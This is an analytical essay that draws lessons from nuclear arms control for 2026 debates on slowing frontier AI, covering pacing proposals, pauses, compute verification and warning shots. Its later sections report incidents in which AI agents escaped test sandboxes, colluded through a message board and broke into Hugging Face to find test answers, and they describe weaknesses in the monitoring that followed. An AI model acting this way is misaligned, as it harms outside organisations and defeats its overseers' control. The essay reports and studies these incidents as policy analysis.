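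The argument explains the shape of the nuclear agreements well. In 1963 the two sides banned the tests they could detect from outside, and in 1972 they limited launchers that satellites could photograph. It explains less well why they never agreed to some limits of the same kind, such as bans on hydrogen bomb tests and on flight tests of multiple-warhead missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the success of the 1972 agreement after the missile freeze of 1964 had failed. But satellites cannot be the whole reason, since the earlier freeze would also have left the Soviet Union far behind. As Daley points out, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

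### Services, laboratories and voters

Governments also contain organisations, such as the armed services and weapons laboratories, that receive money when the country pays for weapons. The air force wanted many more Minutemen than McNamara did, and the weapons laboratories opposed a complete test ban. This financial interest explains the size of the Minuteman force better than any of the three models, and also why the programme survived the discovery that there was no missile gap.

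Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have so much influence only because of the trade-off. If a state could safely accept very intrusive inspections, it could satisfy the other side's hawks. Some opponents did worry mainly about cheating, but others would have objected even to an agreement that everyone kept. The Joint Chiefs, for instance, wanted to keep testing in all environments, so more inspections in the Soviet Union would not have satisfied them.

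Domestic interests explain the 1958 moratorium less well. Eisenhower stopped testing over the objections of the Joint Chiefs and Lewis Strauss, and the Soviet Union, which had no free press or competitive elections, stopped too. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a hawkish American think tank, argues that disarmament movements put much more pressure on democracies than on dictatorships. Khrushchev's decision to resume testing in 1961 fits that view, but his government had originally offered to stop partly to win support abroad.

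The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that hostile states will ever limit the weapons they consider essential to their goals. Stalin's response to the Baruch Plan is a good example. But the claim is hard to test, because after any agreement one can say that the weapons a state gave up were not essential.

Domestic change can also help rivals reach agreements. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that political upheaval in one country makes its rivals less sure of their old assumptions. Rivals who had expected only cheating may then risk an agreement, but only with close monitoring. Her argument fits the 1987 missile treaty better than the 1963 and 1972 treaties, which had no inspectors.

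The explanations are partly compatible, because an agreement can fail at several stages. Stalin probably did not want the agreement offered in 1946. Washington rejected the hydrogen bomb test ban before anyone had proposed it to Moscow. Talks on a comprehensive test ban failed in 1963 over inspections, though the Senate might have rejected the treaty anyway. Monitoring was less often the decisive obstacle in the early cases, when neither government strongly wanted to stop.

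### Few cases, and only the ones people survived

Seven episodes are too few to separate these causes. They all involve the same two countries, and often the same officials, and each episode affected the next. The 1958 halt and the 1963 treaty both dealt with testing and grew out of the fallout scare, so they are closer to one success than to two independent ones. The contrast between rival advances and shared dangers also depends on how one classifies the Cuban crisis. A War on the Rocks review of a wider range of agreements found that rivals have reached them in tense periods as well as calm ones.

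Choosing famous episodes creates another bias. Historians remember when leaders argued about a weapon or signed a treaty. They are less likely to notice projects that officials quietly dropped, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. They are also less likely to notice the many years when nobody proposed restraint, which makes it look more common.

Survival distorts the record as well. Had a bomb exploded at Goldsboro or the Cuban crisis ended in war, there might have been much stronger restraint, or no functioning government left to exercise it. The available cases include only shocks that stopped short of a nuclear explosion by accident or a nuclear war, so they cannot show how leaders would have responded to either. As with the weapons accidents, a good record is weak evidence that the risk was low. With a 5 percent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance of getting through twenty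 years without one would be:

0.95^20 ≈ 36 percent

Even a 10 percent annual risk of disaster would leave about a 12 percent chance of getting through twenty years without one. People who came through by luck could easily mistake it for proof that the safeguards had worked.

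## Whether the leader in AI can slow down: arguments from the arms race

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies said publicly that frontier AI was advancing too fast. Most people in the debate that followed accept that American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. They disagree about how much of that lead the United States can give up for safety, and about whether China would slow down too. Many cite the history of the nuclear arms race to support their positions.

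### Slowing down while staying ahead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the main proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make models safer.

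By "pacing" he means that companies keep training new models but take longer over it. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, because the law makes some kinds of coordination difficult.
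3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and work out how to verify them.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours, although Hassabis added that the details needed work. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

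In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He proposed a law with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic had already dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety criticised that decision when it organised a public statement against the company that November.

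Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, and he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead if they slow by more than that. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* put the lead at "at least several months" and set a goal of 12 to 24 months. The company hoped to reach that goal through tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. The year or two that Amodei wants to gain is about as long as the lead Anthropic hopes for, and probably longer than the lead it described.

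Anthropic also thinks that talks with China have the best prospects when the American lead is large. The nuclear record only partly supports this. The Soviet Union accepted the 1963 test ban and the 1964 production cuts when it was far behind, but it rejected the Baruch Plan and the 1964 missile freeze, both of which would have kept it behind. So a large lead may be compatible with an agreement on reporting accidents, but it could make China less willing to accept a limit on capabilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that hold back Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its estimates against other people's.

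### Pausing before negotiating

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks Amodei's plan would provide too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so most of that time would have to come from an agreement with China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume and go as slowly as it could without losing.

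Lifland also estimates that the waiting period Amodei proposes, at 60 to 90 days, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day version, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept using it. Both figures are medians from the group's own model and very uncertain, but they are far short of a year or two. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, and he has other measures in mind.

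Nuclear history offers some support for slowing down first. In 1964 Khrushchev followed Johnson in cutting the production of bomb material, though neither country gave up much. The 1958 halt in testing was a bigger sacrifice, and it followed offers that each side had made conditional on the other's behaviour. Neither superpower stopped a weapons programme it considered vital and then waited to see how its rival would respond. Sakharov thought that an American halt on the hydrogen bomb would not have changed Soviet policy.

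The AI Futures Project has a partial answer, because the pause it proposes would end if negotiations failed. Henry Smyth defended restraint on the hydrogen bomb in the same way, but Strauss warned that a reversal could look hostile. Restarting also takes time, as the American laboratories found in 1961 after their test teams had dispersed. AI companies could probably restart faster if they kept their researchers, because a pause would leave the data centres running and let the companies keep selling existing models.

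### The view that a pause is surrender

David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, argues that slowing down would let adversaries who don't worry about safety catch up. Berkowitz reports that Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks said that if they did not, he would conclude that they wanted regulation in their favour or were trying to influence the election.

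Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which published their article, argues at more length that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. It adds that China knows it is behind in several critical areas and would gain from slowing the leader. The institute sees the same pattern in Germany's treatment of the Versailles Treaty and in Soviet arms control.

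The Soviet record on arms agreements is mixed. The Soviet Union secretly prepared to end the test moratorium and ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing a ban on such weapons in 1972. But it mostly kept to the 1963 test ban and the 1972 limits on missile launchers, which the United States could check with its own equipment. This record is a reason to distrust agreements that nobody can verify, but a weaker reason to reject all agreements. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* notes that some American hawks cite the Soviet agreements as a model for dealing with China. It is also not unusual to want a treaty for selfish reasons. The 1970 American proposal to ban tests of multiple-warhead missiles, for example, would have preserved an American lead.

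Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, replies that people who expect a slower United States to lose the race misread China's capabilities. The comparison with the missile gap works well for chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, its American competitor. The comparison works less well for AI models, where the American lead is a matter of months. During the missile gap, many Americans also wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was already ahead or about to be. Few people say that of China now. The more common fear is that China would overtake a slower United States, and photographs are less useful for disproving that prediction than for disproving a claim about existing missiles.

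The White House has mostly sided with those who want to go faster. In March 2026 it asked Congress not to create a federal AI regulator and described "global AI dominance" as the national strategy (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). In May Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models because he did not want to hinder the American lead over China, and in June he signed a weaker version. After Amodei's September essay, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

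The government has since taken modest steps. Amodei's second essay mentions a planned hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord that encourages companies to adopt measures similar to admitting outside evaluators. Like the 1963 hotline, these steps do not limit anyone's programme, which probably made them easier to accept.

### Talking to China while it is behind

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, draws a more hopeful conclusion from China's weakness and wants a new détente based on AI arms control. In his account, the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, so the first agreements came only in the 1970s. He argues that China has reason to talk now because it is behind and exposed to an American cyberattack. He compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. If China feared that the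 American lead was about to become decisive, it might act first, for example by taking control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

Ferguson overstates the contrast with the Soviet Union, since Moscow insisted on rough parity only for agreements that would fix the size of its forces. The period of American nuclear monopoly also weakens his argument. In 1946 the Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable, as he says China is now, and it refused to let in inspectors who might have discovered how weak it was. China could react the same way. Its weakness gives it a reason to want limits on American AI, but also to reject limits that would keep it in second place.

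Ferguson is more convincing about the danger of frightening the weaker side. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because the American lead had grown so large. Ferguson credits Truman's government with striking self-restraint during its monopoly and sees much less of it in Washington today. But Truman's restraint came partly from a shortage of bombs and a belief that the monopoly would last. Nobody expects the AI lead to last that long without further action. Anthropic thought others would match Mythos, its powerful model for finding software flaws, within 6 to 18 months.

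In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison called for American and Chinese leaders to discuss AI arms control. They pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had found some common interests even while racing, such as keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Only the United States and China could train the most advanced AI models, so for a short time they could set rules between themselves. Kissinger and Allison proposed a private meeting of the two presidents, followed by a joint group of scientists and eventually an international agency.

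Kissinger and Allison rejected proposals for a pause, grouping the six-month pause that Musk had demanded with plans to abolish AI or place it under a world body. They said that all of these repeated earlier nuclear proposals, which had failed because they required leading states to give up sovereignty. This is a fair description of the Baruch Plan but not of the 1958 test moratorium, which required no government to hand over authority. They also claimed more broadly that no great power had ever forgone a new technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. The hydrogen bomb decision supports this claim, but it is weak evidence about a temporary halt that both sides observe.

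### How fast a pause uses up a lead

Amodei's rule that a country can slow down only by the length of its lead assumes that the rival would keep going at the same speed. Some of China's progress, however, comes from copying American work. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and stops for *p* months. While the rival is behind, it closes the gap by one month every month, with the help of copying. Once it has caught up it has nothing left to copy, and continues at a fraction *v* of its earlier speed. Then:

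- if *p* is no longer than *L*, the leader is still ahead by *L* − *p*
- if *p* is longer than *L*, the leader is behind by *v* × (*p* − *L*)

The value of *v* is 1 for a fully independent rival and 0 for one that can only copy. The table uses six months as a rough figure for the present lead and also includes both ends of the range that Anthropic wants. The last row uses the hydrogen bomb lead and the delay in York's worst plausible case.

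| Lead at the start | Pause | Independent rival (*v* = 1) | Partly dependent rival (*v* = 0.5) | Rival that can only copy (*v* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months behind | 3 months behind | Level |
| 12 months | 12 months | Level | Level | Level |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months behind | 6 months behind | Level |
| 24 months | 12 months | 12 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
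| 36 months (hydrogen bomb) | 41 months | 5 months behind | 2.5 months behind | Level |

A rival that can only copy the leader never overtakes it, and falls behind again once the leader restarts. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have stayed close largely through distillation and gaps in export controls. If so, *v* could be well below 1, and a pause would be less dangerous than it would be under Amodei's rule. But Anthropic also describes Chinese researchers as world-class, so *v* is unlikely to be close to zero.

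Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping does. A leader that works at three-quarters speed for two years gives up the same six months as one that stops for six:

(1 − 0.75) × 24 months = 6 months

Theft could erase a lead in AI even without a pause, because a trained model is a set of files and a rival that stole them would catch up at once. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal its way to the frontier. He thinks companies could use a slowdown to improve their security, which might protect the lead.

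Parrack's main argument is that the United States has a more important lead in computing power, or compute, which he puts at about nine to one over China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor. Researchers cannot divide all their work into parallel tasks, so he estimates that the American company's research is only about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. It could then work at about 53 percent of its full speed (1 ÷ 1.9) and still match its rival's pace. If a pause had left it six months behind, it could catch up in about seven months, because it would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month.

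The estimate is a little hard to reconcile with the present lead. With a speed advantage of 1.9, American companies should gain almost 11 months on their rivals each year, yet they are only a few months ahead. Copying may be closing most of the gap, or the advantage may be too recent to show, since AI has only recently begun to speed up research. Extra chips may also help less than Parrack thinks. His calculation for catching up also assumes that both sides have equally capable models, but a rival that had pulled ahead would have better AI to do its research.

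### Whether an AI lead would last and decide the outcome

York could accept a few months' delay on the hydrogen bomb because a first test was far from a usable force. With AI, the first country to reach a new capability may be able to use it sooner and gain more from it. Anthropic expects that a government could put a new military capability into use within weeks. It also expects a lead to grow by itself, because a country with more compute can run more experiments, and better models help build even better ones. If so, even a small lead could become permanent.

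Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a marginally better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. The nuclear monopoly partly supports this doubt, since the United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and still could not make Stalin accept its terms. But it had few bombs and could not quickly make more, whereas a company can run many copies of a new model as soon as it has trained it.

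Daley argues that two negotiating countries can both gain from exchanging warnings about their progress if each expects the other to catch up again. But if a large enough lead would give one country a lasting advantage, the country behind may want warnings, while the leader has little reason to provide them. Arms control between the superpowers rested partly on the knowledge that each could destroy the other, and AI may never produce a comparable balance.

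### Whether the danger threatens the builder too

Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other kind of national strength. This possible loss of control is the main reason slowing down may make more sense for AI than it did for the hydrogen bomb. A country that built hydrogen bombs could usually expect them to explode only when it chose. Amodei fears that a more capable group of misaligned agents, whose aims differ from their developers' aims, could soon take over much of the internet. Such a group would threaten both American and Chinese computers.

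The AI case therefore seems closer to the payoff table for a shared danger, in which both sides prefer to stop if they trust each other, than to the one in which each side always does better to continue. But in that table the danger grows with each programme, as fallout grew with each test. With AI, one failure might be enough to cause disaster. If the United States were six months ahead and stopped for good while China carried on independently, the dangerous system would arrive about six months later, in China. Stopping alone would then gain only a little time, which helps to explain why Lifland, who wants to pause first, considers a deal with Beijing so important.

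People who consider loss of control unlikely have much less reason to accept this comparison. Berkowitz also sees no sign in China of the alarm that American executives expressed in September. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, suspects that Beijing is interested in safeguards mainly as a way to reduce the American lead. Anthropic, which has no incentive to praise its Chinese competitors, reports that a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about safety, but adds that their companies' practices have not caught up.

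### Private companies and their customers

Only governments bought nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower could stop all American tests himself, even though the laboratories objected. Frontier AI is built by private companies that compete for sales and lose money if they alone slow down. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that these companies' laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations.

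A voluntary pause by one company is therefore harder than a government's halt, but governments can still control the companies. In June 2026, as Goldstein describes, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. A government could also slow research without stopping sales. Parrack's version of pacing would cap the compute companies spend on developing new models but let them keep selling existing ones. The test moratorium similarly allowed warhead production to continue, which made it easier to accept but less useful for limiting the arsenals.

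### Whether governments can monitor computing

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that AI and nuclear weapons both need scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs many advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. A few companies design and make most of these chips, and satellites can detect large data centres. In principle, inspectors could therefore track chips roughly as they track nuclear material.

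Daley works through a possible agreement between the United States and China:

1. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation.
2. AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large computing clusters would keep records that they could not alter without leaving traces.
3. A joint secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and with other evidence.
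4. If something did not match, the secretariat could ask for limited access to the site.

Both countries could keep building more capable models under this agreement, so it would provide warning but would not slow development. It would also need help from other countries that host many chips.

As with nuclear inspections, records that reassure one country might expose the other's secrets. Special chips might reduce this problem by proving how they had been used without revealing the training method, much as the factory sensor under the 1987 missile treaty identified banned missiles without exposing details of permitted ones. Daley warns that progress on one part of the problem can worsen another. Better AI tools would help inspectors find violations but also help them work out secrets from the same records.

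Chips are harder to control than bomb material. They have countless ordinary uses, so owning many of them is not a "red light" in the way an unlicensed uranium mine was meant to be. Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation, so any fixed limit on computation would become looser over time. Once someone has trained a model, others can copy it without using the original chips again. In a June report that Goldstein quotes, Anthropic warned that developers could hide a training run far more easily than a government could hide a missile silo, and that whoever continued during a pause "could inherit the lead".

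Supporters of AI treaties often point out that technology has solved verification problems before. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Tim Fist gives the example of seismic monitoring, which made it possible to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests. However, scientists from both blocs agreed on a monitoring network in 1958, and governments did not conclude a complete ban until 1996. This delay is one reason to begin the technical work early, as the Institute for Progress recommends. It wants the American government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and notes that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the ability to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

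Export controls carry a different risk, which is that the leader may overestimate how long its lead will last. General Groves overestimated how long the American monopoly would last partly because he was buying up the world's best uranium ore. Estimates of the chips China can make or buy are based on much better public evidence than he had, but a country with fewer chips may find other ways to use or obtain them.

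### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks nuclear comparisons have misdirected AI policy. She examines how they treat command and control, safety, and the race to build the first bomb. On command and control, American presidents can order a nuclear launch on their own authority, and the heads of AI companies have similarly concentrated power over whether to release a model. Gibbons finds this comparison useful as a warning about leaving such decisions to single individuals. But releasing a model differs from ordering a launch because it gives the public a tool, and the harm depends on what other people do with it.

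That difference weakens any plan that relies only on the restraint of a few leaders. A hotline between Washington and Beijing could help prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not stop a criminal from misusing a model that anyone can download. Kissinger and Allison accepted much of this criticism in advance. They listed private development, the difficulty of counting something digital, and the speed of progress as reasons why old treaties would not simply transfer to AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, also finds traditional arms control unsuited to very advanced AI, and proposes as one alternative an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

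These objections are stronger against copying particular nuclear institutions than against using the history to test general claims, such as that a leader never stops or that a weaker rival always refuses to talk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, similarly concludes that historical comparisons can inform policy even when the technologies differ.

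Gibbons wants to give the American government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, so her criticism of the comparison is not an argument for going faster. She is particularly concerned about its use to justify a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition "Manhattan Project 2". The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for a race with China, because the German programme that its scientists feared was far behind, and the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

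## Whether an AI accident would bring restraint

Some people who want AI development to slow down doubt that companies or governments will choose to slow it until something goes wrong. They put their hopes in a warning shot, an incident that does real harm but leaves time to act before a worse one. They often cite the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent, since the hotline and the test ban followed within a year, although the crisis contributed to the test ban mostly indirectly. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, and the response to those incidents is a first, small trial of the idea.

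### How a warning is supposed to work

Most of the dangers of advanced AI have not happened yet. A politician who limits AI now immediately costs companies money, and perhaps weakens the country's position against China, to prevent something many voters associate with films. An accident would give doubters evidence and make the danger feel real. For a short time, governments might then pass measures that had no chance before, if somebody had already drafted them.

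How far an accident should change someone's mind depends partly on what that person believed beforehand. Suppose a sceptic sees a 10 percent chance that companies are losing control of their models, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a certain kind of accident is three times as likely if they are. After one such accident, the sceptic's odds should be:

(1 ÷ 9) × 3 = 1 ÷ 3, or a 25 percent chance

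Someone who began at 50 percent should move to 75 percent, so the two would still disagree after seeing the same event. Three independent accidents would bring the sceptic to 75 percent as well. But a sceptic who attributes each accident to an ordinary software fault, since repaired, would multiply their odds by a number close to 1 each time and hardly change their estimate.

### Why people might draw the wrong lesson

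In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a halt to frontier AI development. In *Will there be warning shots?*, published on the book's website, they advise against waiting for a clear warning. People once expected the world to take notice when an AI first lied to its makers or tried to escape. By August 2025, models had done both in laboratory tests, and the response was muted. Yudkowsky and Soares expected each further step to seem like old news.

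They also argue that a disaster people can survive will almost certainly come from a fairly weak system, which makes it easy to blame something other than the development of stronger systems. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say the world needed better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, companies could say a smarter model would have detected the trick.

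The cause of an accident might also remain in dispute. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. To blame a pandemic on AI, investigators would have to show that someone had engineered the pathogen and that a model had given important help. The best evidence might be a company's records of conversations with its model, but the company may not have kept them, and an attacker who ran a downloaded model would leave no such records. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the possibility of a laboratory leak did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research.

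Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, but people are used to them, and the obvious response is to buy AI for defence. A striking military success with AI would probably make rivals build faster, as Sputnik did. An accident in which developers lose control of a model is more like nuclear fallout, because it also threatens the country that built the model.

The most serious objection is that the danger may be irreversible before it is obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not try to take over in a clumsy way that people could stop. They assume a fairly sharp gap between systems people can contain and systems they cannot. If abilities grow gradually and companies run many copies of each model, some might cause serious trouble before any could take over. It is hard to know in advance whether progress will be that gradual, and it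 would be unwise to rely on it.

An accident is also less useful as a warning if nobody can find its cause. When a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and redesign it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what produced it.

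### What earlier disasters led to

Disasters outside the arms race have sometimes produced international agreements quickly.

| Event | Harm across borders | What existed beforehand | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | None | The IAEA | No binding agreement |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Worldwide | A United Nations environment programme and substitutes for the chemicals | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
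| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | Much of Europe | The IAEA, with technical and legal staff | Two treaties within five months |
| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | Very little | The IAEA and the treaties of 1986 | A non-binding action plan |

Five conditions seem to have helped: a clear cause, harm in several countries, an established body that could bring governments together, governments with roughly shared interests, and a ready remedy. Chernobyl met all five. Soviet officials tried to hide the accident, but workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so governments didn't have to argue about where to negotiate.

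These are a few famous cases, and in hindsight one can usually find conditions that fit a success. The content of the agreements matters more for AI. The Chernobyl treaties required governments to warn each other about an accident and arranged for help after one. Like the channels of communication in the nuclear cases, they did not limit anyone's reactors. The Montreal Protocol did stop production of the dangerous chemicals, but the largest manufacturer had profitable substitutes to sell, and companies have no such substitute for frontier AI.

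Three Mile Island suggests that a smaller accident can still help an industry respond to a later, larger one. After the accident, American power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and after Chernobyl the industry used it as the model for a worldwide association.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using versions less likely to refuse to help with attacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models got in on 11 July and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July.

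The direct harm was small. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. The models' conduct was more alarming. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had worked together through a message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, add that OpenAI had missed several chances to notice, the first in late May. Because the agents were not especially stealthy, this supports the fear that people could miss a model that was trying to hide.

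Reports of incidents at other companies soon followed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also entered real organisations' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had done the same. In a September assessment of its own cases, Anthropic said that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The configuration mistake and the models were each partly to blame.

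The public might easily have heard nothing. California and New York require AI companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, as *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. In September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another case that OpenAI had been slow to disclose.

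### What stopped and what went on

The table sorts the main responses by the five kinds of restraint.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind of restraint | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI stops one type of training on its newest models for two weeks | Halt | Smaller training runs, and training at other companies |
| From August | OpenAI strengthens isolation and monitoring | Safety devices and procedures | Work towards releasing its next model |
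| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models | Halt | Training at other companies |
| From 1 October | OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access | Ban on one activity | The training itself |
| September | The United States and China agree to create a channel for reporting AI incidents | Channel of communication | Development in both countries |
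| By November | A White House accord encourages companies to accept outside checks | Safety devices and procedures | Development and releases |
| 16 November | OpenAI names its first outside assessors | Safety devices and procedures | Development and releases |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss AI at a summit | Channel of communication | Development in both countries |
| By 4 December | Members of Congress have put forward three major bills | None yet | Development and releases |

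OpenAI described the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. It did this partly because of the break-in, but also because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

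The new monitoring system looks for signs that a model is trying to get past its limits. Fortune (2026) reports that it should raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they must stop the run. Officers watching the early missile radars had about as little time, but a mistaken decision to retaliate could have started a war, whereas stopping a run unnecessarily wastes some computing. One weakness of the system is that it relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is doing.

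The safeguards did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that the model reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company had left a few connections open for purposes such as record-keeping, and its own testing agents found a way to the internet through nearly all of them. It now plans to keep its frontier training offline until it considers the safeguards good enough.

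EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) that by November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outsiders to work on OpenAI's premises.

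The two pauses add up to 25 days. The monitoring may slow OpenAI by more than that, because it uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, the company could do this share of the monitored work:

1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83 percent

The missing 17 percent would equal about two months of work a year. The real delay is probably smaller, since the company can buy more chips and does not monitor everything it does. Even so, a permanent procedure can delay work more than a widely reported pause.

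No other leading company is known to have paused with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause. That argument was hard to reconcile with the break-ins by its own models. The following month, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

### Washington and Beijing

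The two governments agreed to the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI when Xi visited the White House in September. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and make rivals less likely to misread each other. She does not count them as arms control because they contain no means of enforcement or verification and would not slow development in either country.

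The November summit in Shenzhen added little in writing. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

Congress has considered stronger measures. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. This is the closest any of the American responses comes to a cap, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

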